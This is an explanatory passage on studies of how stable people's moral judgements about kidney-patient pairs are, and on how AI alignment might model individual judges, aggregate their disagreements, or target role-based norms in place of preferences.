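Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether even one person's judgements stay consistent. Participants answered 60 questions about pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order. In the second of two studies, which had 82 participants, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and weight.

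| Repeated pair | How participants' choices split (%) | Answers matching a participant's own usual choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99–1 or wider | 99.0–99.6 |
| Controversial pair 1 | 63–37 | 85.8 |
| Controversial pair 2 | 53–47 | 86.4 |
| Controversial pair 3 | 72–28 | 87.9 |

Across both studies, participants departed from their usual answer to controversial questions about 10 to 18 percent of the time. Accidental selections are unlikely to explain this, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. Statistical models fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions also made significantly different predictions.

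But individuals were much more consistent than the group. On the second controversial pair, the group was almost evenly split, yet participants gave their own usual answer 86.4 percent of the time. If each had answered 20 times by tossing a coin, that figure would have been only about 59 percent. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly steady views, so it would be a mistake to treat it all as rater noise.

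People changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. This could mean they considered the two patients on a par, but a near-tie between two ordinary scores would produce the same pattern. Interviews can help because people explain how they decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants discussed their choices between kidney patients. They weighed the same characteristics differently, used shortcuts, sometimes changed their minds and sometimes lacked confidence because they wanted more information.

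A model that gives each characteristic a fixed weight can miss such shortcuts. For example, somebody might always choose the patient who would gain at least ten more years of life than the other, and consider dependents only if the difference is smaller. In a weighted sum, enough dependents could outweigh any number of years. A forced choice also doesn't show whether the person would have preferred to ask a question first.

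### Deciding without a single objective

Modelling each judge separately suits decisions that belong to one person. The kidney study supports this, since most participants had a fairly steady view even when the group was split. But the approach requires many answers from each person, and when a decision affects others, somebody must still choose whose model to use. For example, two medics whose systems each match their own judgement might treat the same two casualties in opposite orders.

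A kidney exchange needs one policy, so it has to combine people's views, and it can choose the rule for doing so openly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss several alternatives to giving everyone equal weight. Copyright holders could have a veto over a system that copies their stories, even if most users would enjoy it. Judgements of harm could give more weight to the people most affected, who often know more about it, or to whoever objects most strongly. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* instead draws patient weights at random from the range of views in its survey, so less common views sometimes decide. People still disagree under these rules, but they can see whose views prevailed and argue for a different rule.

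A system can also report the disagreement to whoever has to decide. Instead of ranking two patients, it might say that 53 percent of people would choose one and 47 percent the other, and give their reasons. It must then keep each judge's answers separate, because a pooled score can't distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one. A transplant committee has time to use this information, but a medic under fire may not.

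Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences should be the target at all. They point out that raters in RLHF are usually judging whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or truthful, rather than saying what they want for themselves. The raters' comparisons are then evidence about the standard. They argue that developers should align a system with standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good assistant, for example, would help a user think through a hard choice without claiming to know the best option, and would refuse to harm others on the user's behalf. They accept that a single reward can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people readily trade one aim off against another.

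This would change what a triage system learns from a medic who favours their own unit. A system matched to the medic's preferences would copy this favouritism, while a norm for medics could forbid it. People who would rank the casualties differently might still agree on that norm. But they can disagree about norms too, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to decide the norms for general-purpose assistants. Any agreement may also need revising. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a model trained on past comparisons keeps optimising for the preferences people had at the time, even as they and the world change.
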